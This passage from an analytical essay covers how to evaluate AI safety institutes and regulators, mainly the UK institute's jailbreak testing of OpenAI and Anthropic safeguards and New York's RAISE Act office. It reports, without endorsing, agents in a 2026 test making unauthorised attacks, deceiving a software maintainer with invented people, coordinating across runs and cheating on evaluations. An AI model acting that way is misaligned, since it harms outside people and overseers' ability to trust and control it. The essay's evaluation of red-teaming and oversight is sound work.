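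| Safeguards tested | What testers found | What the developer did | Who else was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak filters, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | A range of flaws, some before release and some after | Strengthened the filters and redesigned its safeguards after one finding | Public bug bounties and other expert teams |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (May to August 2025) | More than a dozen reported flaws | Changed the product, its enforcement of its policies and its filters | Other testers, for over 5,000 hours |
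| OpenAI's hacking safeguards, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A universal jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | Updated the safeguards several times | Outside red-teaming campaigns |
| OpenAI's hacking safeguards, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Worked to fix the specific ones reported | Four private firms for over a month, plus a large automated search |

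This is good evidence for the first four links. The institute had access, found real flaws and reported them, and the developers changed their products in response. In 2025 its testers and OpenAI's engineers met about once a week, so the engineers could fix a flaw and the testers could then attack the new version.

The last link, from fixes to safer models, is much weaker. The institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because, according to OpenAI, the version it received had a configuration problem. It expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported. If an expert needs five hours to find one jailbreak and, once it is fixed, five more to find another, the fix has hardly slowed a determined attacker.

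The 2025 work on biological safeguards provides the best evidence that a product became safer. The institute judged that OpenAI's full system had become substantially stronger over those months. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. The testers had attacked the system repeatedly as it changed, as the fifth link requires, but they were also judging improvements they had helped to make.

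Credit is also hard to divide between the two governments. OpenAI describes their work separately. The American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and the UK institute worked on the biological safeguards. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" without saying which team found what. If each institute counted all the flaws Anthropic describes, adding their totals would count each of those flaws twice.

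### Would someone else have found them?

Anthropic writes that the discovery prompted it to restructure its safeguards, which is strong evidence that the report caused the redesign. The statement is weak evidence about what would have happened without the testers, because Anthropic could have written the same thing if a bug-bounty hunter had been about to report the same flaw.

OpenAI's account gives more direct evidence that few others would have found some of the flaws. The institute could see how OpenAI's internal monitors reasoned and could work without risking a ban, and OpenAI writes that some of the failures the institute found would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. This also suggests that fixing them may have prevented less harm than the number of reports implies, because criminals would have struggled to find them. The flaws that most need fixing are those that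 attackers would find before other testers do.

By 2026 the institute's access was less unusual. The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 could also see the monitor's reasoning and get instant feedback on what the filters had flagged. They started on 3 June, five weeks before the date on the system card, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

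This may be the best public sign that the institute finds flaws other testers miss, but OpenAI gives no dates for the institute's rounds. If the last round came after OpenAI had fixed everything the private firms and the automated search had found, the institute's findings were flaws those testers had missed. If the rounds ran alongside the other testing, the firms might have found the same flaws soon afterward.

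With access to the developers' records, an evaluator could sort the flaws. Suppose the institute reports 12:

- seven that other testers would have found before release;
- three that they would have found after release but before anyone misused them;
- two that would have come to light only through misuse.

An evaluator who counts reports would credit the institute with finding 12 flaws. Counting only the flaws that the release would otherwise have contained gives five, and counting only those that would have caused harm gives two.

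The developers' records can mislead too, because nobody else can find a flaw after the developer fixes it. Other testers might have found 9 of the 12 flaws given another month, but the records would show them finding none. One solution is to keep a copy of the unfixed version and give it to a second team that doesn't know what the institute found. If that team finds 9 of the 12, the institute's unique contribution is about three flaws.

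Tracing findings also misses any improvements developers make before testing begins, and it covers only developers that chose to cooperate.

### The 17 days without new models

The first link, the UK institute's early access to new models, broke for a few weeks in autumn 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course, according to The Business Times' *US reverses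 course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The request must have come before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

The model releases that Kelly describes don't all fall within the 17 days either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 were out by 22 September, two days before the news broke. An American official had called the review standing policy, but the institute did get to test GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator can't tell from the public record when the policy began or how consistently the White House applied it.

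If dates and access were clear, comparing tested and untested models would be a useful natural experiment, one in which an outside event decides who gets the treatment. If the institute's tests make models safer, outsiders should find more serious flaws in the untested models after release than in the tested ones.

Suppose 60% of new models would have a serious flaw at release without any government test, and 30% would after a UK test. The American review was meant to take place first, so it may have made up for some of the missing UK testing. If it reduced the share of flawed models by two-thirds as much as a UK test, 40% of the models the UK didn't test would have a serious flaw. Among four models, an average of 1.6 would be flawed, compared with 1.2 if the UK institute had tested them, a difference too small to detect.

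Other factors also made the contrast less clear. Private firms could keep testing. In the same week that access returned, President Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents, which could raise the number of known flaws whether or not models had become less safe. The institute also continued to study models it already had. On 28 September, AISI's *Blog* reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding came too late to change the release, unless the testers had already told OpenAI privately.

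The interruption can still help with process tracing. Once the institute had access again, it could have attacked GPT-6 Sol as OpenAI first released it, then put the same effort into attacking the release version of GPT-6 Astra. If it quickly found a serious flaw in GPT-6 Sol that no American or private tester had reported, that would be close to smoking-gun evidence that its tests matter. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is necessary because the institute has found flaws in nearly everything it tests.

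The episode is better evidence of how fragile the institute's access is. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and Narayan credited a summit with King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Neither explanation shows whether the developers wanted the tests back, which would have suggested they found them useful. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

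### Harm from the institute's own tests

An evaluation also has to trace the harm that a body causes. In July 2026 the UK institute set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated company networks, and some of them attacked real people and projects instead. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions.

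| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

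The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the model behaves this way than nine independent runs would be.

Tracing the harm through the five-link chain shows that much of it came from the institute's own choices. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which was common practice among testers. Some runs also had a faulty task description that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so the institute's general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

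The institute had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The same day, the institute published its finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but both reports were reasons to watch the agents more closely.

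Recording the harm as zero because the maintainer refused the code would understate the risk. If a maintainer would accept such code one time in ten, and the code would then cause $5 million of damage, the attempt's expected cost was $500,000.

The evaluator should also count the testing the institute lost. On 28 July staff stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute has since worked on finer control over internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that tasks are solvable as intended. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Some pre-release testing continued, since the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

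The incident also produced knowledge, and AISI described the behaviour as the kind it exists to uncover. Some of that knowledge would have emerged without it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, and that models sometimes compromised outside systems. Anthropic found four more incidents in tests built by a different partner, where a mistake had connected its models to the internet. The UK incident added evidence of an agent deceiving real people over a sustained period, which AISI had never seen so clearly.

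An evaluator has to use the same counterfactual for the benefits and the harm. If another tester would have run the same risky evaluation, the institute deserves less blame for the incident, but also less credit for finding flaws, because other testers would probably have found many of them too. If nobody else tests models so thoroughly, the institute deserves more credit and more blame.

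## How can a new body be set up so that its effect can be measured?

Evaluators usually start work after a body has been running for years, so they are limited to the comparisons its past decisions allow. They can measure its effect much better if it makes some of its decisions at random. The best precedent is California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, which randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

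*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms picked by lottery for safety inspections with 409 eligible firms that were not picked. Each picked firm was matched with one in the same industry and region that was as close as possible in size.

| Outcome | Inspected firms relative to the others | 95% range |
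|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year | −9.4% | Excludes zero |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | Excludes zero |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The drop in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Injury costs fell more than the number of injuries did, so the average injury became about 18% cheaper (0.74 ÷ 0.906 = 0.82), which suggests that inspections prevented some of the worst ones. The results make a job loss of more than half a percent unlikely, but they don't rule out a sizeable loss of sales.

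The lottery removed regression to the mean, because a bad year did not make an inspection more likely. But an inspection could still raise the number of injuries a firm recorded, because inspectors often find gaps in a firm's injury log and tell the firm to fill them. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large factories whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The study therefore counted workers' compensation claims, since inspections don't change a firm's reasons for recording those.

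### What a lottery of inspections leaves out

The same three economists later studied a lottery run by the federal regulator, OSHA, among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that 13,251 establishments took part between 2001 and 2010, about 16 times as many as in California. Those picked had 3% fewer injuries that caused days off work, over the year of the inspection and the three years after it. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

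Inspectors visited only about 80% of the establishments picked, and they visited 24% of the others within the next three years. The researchers still compared all the establishments by lottery result, because dropping the ones that inspectors missed would have undone the randomness. Dividing 3% by 0.8 gives an effect of about 4% for each establishment inspected. Dividing instead by the gap in inspection rates, 0.80 − 0.24, gives about 5%, though this is rough because the late visits had less time to have an effect.

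The gap between 9.4% and 3% may reflect different regulators and workplaces. It may also reflect chance, since small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects. Even the smaller effect looks like good value, because each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

Neither study measured the effect of having a safety regulator compared with having none. Levine told Congress that the method misses the effect of the threat of inspection on other workplaces, and the effect of rules that firms obey whether or not anyone inspects them.

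| | Uninspected firms | Inspected firms | Effect of an inspection | Average for all firms | Effect of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms ignore the threat | 100 | 95 | −5 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| The threat prevents 15 injuries everywhere | 85 | 80 | −5 | 84.5 | −15.5 |

The lottery gives the same estimate in both rows, although the regulator does 31 times as much good in the second. To measure the effect of the threat of inspection, a regulator could randomly assign regions to different inspection rates. It could announce that it will inspect 5% of firms in some regions and 30% in others, then compare the uninspected firms in the two groups. This needs many regions and many firms, so it would suit a regulator of AI in hiring or lending far better than a regulator of frontier developers.

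### Thresholds written into law

When a body can't use a lottery, a legal threshold can sometimes take its place. A firm with $501 million in revenue is probably much like one with $499 million, but New York's act puts extra duties only on the first. Comparing firms on either side of such a line is called regression discontinuity:

effect = (average outcome approaching the line from above) − (average outcome approaching it from below)

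Suppose safety scores rise with revenue. An evaluator fits one line to the firms below $500 million and another to the firms above it, then compares the two lines' values at $500 million. If the lower line ends at 60 points and the upper one starts at 68, the estimated effect of the extra duties is 8 points. Comparing the average firm above the threshold with the average firm below it would overstate the law's effect, because larger firms would score higher even without the law.

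The method needs many firms near the threshold. If scores at similar firms vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is about 4 points with 400 firms on each side and more than 40 points with four. There are probably fewer than four frontier developers on each side, and they grow so fast that one might jump from $300 million to $900 million in a year without ever being near the threshold.

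New York splits its duties between two levels of developer, much as California does, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, and the large ones have extra duties, such as registering and sending in regular risk summaries. The fines for failing to report an incident also apply only to large developers, according to the text of the law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A jump in incident reports at the $500 million line between the two groups would therefore be an effect of the penalties, because the duty to report is the same on both sides.

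Firms can also choose which side of a threshold to be on. A developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or delay a contract to keep its revenue under $500 million for the year. Economists call this bunching. The New York act makes bunching harder by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies and counting the computing used for later fine-tuning, but it can't prevent it.

Suppose a law with a revenue threshold has no effect on safety, and that 40 firms would normally fall in each $10 million band of revenue. Half are careful firms that score 80 on safety, and half are careless firms that score 40. If 15 careless firms keep their revenue just below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, the band below it holds 55 firms with an average score of about 55, and the band above holds 25 with an average of 72. The law then appears to raise scores by about 17 points. The uneven counts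 show that the comparison is unreliable, so evaluators check the number of firms on each side before looking at any outcome.

The EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, suit the method better because they will probably cover thousands of firms. Amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026) let small and medium-sized companies meet some of the quality-management duties in a simplified way. An evaluator could compare companies just under and just over the size limit, whose criteria include having fewer than 250 staff. But the EU uses the same limit for many subsidies and other rules, so a jump in outcomes at 250 staff could come from any of them. National authorities could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which firms to inspect, as Cal/OSHA did.

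### A plan for New York's office

New York's DIGIT office will start applying the RAISE Act on 1 January 2027, so there is still time to plan an evaluation. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and got its first full-time employee only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A small new office can't review every developer's safety framework at once, so an evaluator would mainly ask it to choose by lottery which reviews wait.

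Suppose ten large developers register and a lottery picks five to go first. If the changes in their scores would otherwise have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and the study would reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more.

Drawing lots for topics instead would make the study much more sensitive. The act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity for model weights, use of outside testers, incident response, and risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Ten developers with ten topics each make 100 possible reviews. For each developer, the lottery would choose five topics to review in 2027 and leave five for 2028. Even if scores for single topics vary more, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would fall to about 6 points and the study would reliably detect an effect of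 about 8 points.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Publish the plan, save a copy of every framework, and score all 100 topics |
| January 2027 | Draw the lots in public |
| January to June 2027 | The office reviews the 50 early topics |
| January 2028 | An outside panel scores all 100 topics again, and the evaluator publishes the result |
| 2028 | The office reviews the other 50 topics |
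| January 2030 | Three-year analysis of safeguards, incidents and costs |

The panel should not know which topics the office has reviewed, and it should score what developers can document that they did, since a company can quickly improve a framework's wording. The dates fit the law's schedule, because developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and so will each have had a reason to make changes by January 2028, when the office's first annual report is also due. A developer that makes a material change must publish it within 30 days with a justification, which would help the evaluator trace whether a review by the office prompted the change.

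If the early topics rise from 50 to 62 points over the year and the late ones from 50 to 54, the estimated effect of a review is 8 points. Because the topics were chosen by lottery, other events that year should have affected both groups equally on average, though spillovers between topics could make the estimate too low.

A second lottery could determine what the state's new university centre at Binghamton tests. If an outside group measured a model's safeguards against 20 kinds of forbidden request, as in the synthetic control design for a safety institute, ten of them could be drawn at random for the centre to test. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to measure burdens, such as the hours developers spend on compliance and how many days later New Yorkers get new models than people elsewhere. Incidents should be a secondary outcome, counted under one definition throughout.

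California and Illinois are only partial comparisons. The New York act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so the same companies will be subject to all three laws. California is still useful because developers have had to publish frameworks and transparency reports there since January 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for these documents as identical. Any change in the documents during 2027 is therefore unlikely to come from the duty to publish them, and might come from New York's office, its registration system or its deadlines.

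It might also come from Illinois, whose law takes effect on the same day, or from California itself. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing at every stage and a power to shut models down in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California adopts them in 2027, it will stop being a stable comparison halfway through the study, but the lottery will still work.

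With this plan, the state could learn whether its office's reviews change what developers do, and roughly by how much, but not whether the act has made a catastrophe less likely or whether the office is worth having. Developers know that every topic will be reviewed, so they may improve on all of them in advance, and the lottery can't detect an improvement that occurs in both groups.

### Who evaluates, and what the law already requires

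The office shouldn't evaluate itself. The Binghamton centre shouldn't evaluate it either, because the centre will help the office review frameworks. The state comptroller would be a better choice, since its auditors found far more potential violations of New York City's hiring-software law than the city's own agency did.

An evaluator also needs data that the office can't withhold. The act exempts incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests and lets the office choose whether to share them with other government bodies, so an office with embarrassing records could keep them. To prevent this, the comptroller and the office could sign an agreement before January that guarantees access and the right to publish any result. The act would also help an evaluator because developers that black out parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years, and the office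 can write rules that require further reporting.

The act does not require anyone to evaluate the office. From 2028 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised incident totals, any information it considers relevant, and suggested changes to the law. This would help an evaluator, but the report does not have to estimate what would have happened without the office.

The EU has gone further. Article 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets three main deadlines for the European Commission:

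- by 2 August 2028, evaluate how the AI Office is functioning;
- by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, report on the whole act, including how its enforcement is organised;
- by 2 August 2031, assess the act's enforcement.

The Commission will therefore be judging its own office. The article requires it to assess whether the office has enough powers and whether it needs more staff or money. These are sensible questions, but the answers could all be yes even if the office had no effect. The Commission must publish the 2029 report, but for the evaluation of the office, the article mentions only a report to the European Parliament and the Council.

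The July 2026 amendments kept these dates but delayed much of what the Commission is supposed to evaluate. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit will now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so the reports due in August 2028 will cover eight months of those duties instead of two years. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices will begin on the day the reports are due. The amendments also gave the AI Office more companies to supervise, so it will have a wider job in 2028 than when it began enforcing the act.

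Britain has no such clause for its institute, but DSIT (2025), the department's first evaluation strategy, announced an "initial impact and process evaluation" of the institute's first two years. The evaluation was to cover how well the institute had matured and its early effects on AI safety worldwide, with findings due by early 2026. The department does not appear to have published them. The strategy lists small samples and missing counterfactuals among the main problems in evaluating its work. It also commits the department to recording all its evaluations in a public registry, which makes unpublished ones easier to notice.

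### Cost, secrecy, fairness and urgency

DSIT expects evaluations to take about 1–10% of a programme's budget, with a smaller share for large programmes. New York has set aside $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. Applying DSIT's range to that budget gives $104,000 to $1.04 million. Scoring 100 topics twice, with two experts each spending four hours per topic each time, takes 1,600 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $240,000, or about 2% of the budget. The act charges large developers for the office's running costs. If those included the evaluation, ten developers would pay $24,000 each.

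Expert attacks on safeguards would cost more, so a state might reasonably leave them out. The lottery costs almost nothing. The federal inspection study was possible because OSHA had been assigning inspections by lottery for its own purposes and had kept the records.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing details than to doing the study. The average difference between early and late topics reveals nothing about any company's security, and the comptroller's staff could work under the same secrecy rules as the office. With only ten developers, however, readers might guess which company an unusual figure came from, so the evaluator should not publish results company by company.

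Using a lottery to decide whose safety plans get attention first would be unfair, or even reckless, if the office knew that one developer was dangerous and made it wait its turn. The plan can allow for this by letting the office review any topic immediately after a serious incident. The evaluator would still count that topic in the group the lottery assigned it to, as the OSHA researchers did with their unplanned inspections. Like OSHA, the office can also choose the riskiest group first and draw lots only within it. For the remaining reviews, a lottery is arguably fairer than leaving the order to officials whom companies can lobby.

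The hardest objection to this kind of evaluation is that AI changes too quickly. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Randomising the order of reviews largely avoids the dilemma, because the office still does as many reviews in 2027 as it otherwise would. But a result from January 2028 will concern models that developers have since replaced, so it will be a better guide to whether reviews change companies' behaviour than to how safe the newest models are.

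Planning the study late would do more damage than delays in the study itself. Developers have known about the act since 2025, so December 2026 is already an imperfect baseline. After 1 January the office will begin contacting companies, and evaluators will be able to score the frameworks companies had before that contact only if someone has saved the documents and the evidence behind them.
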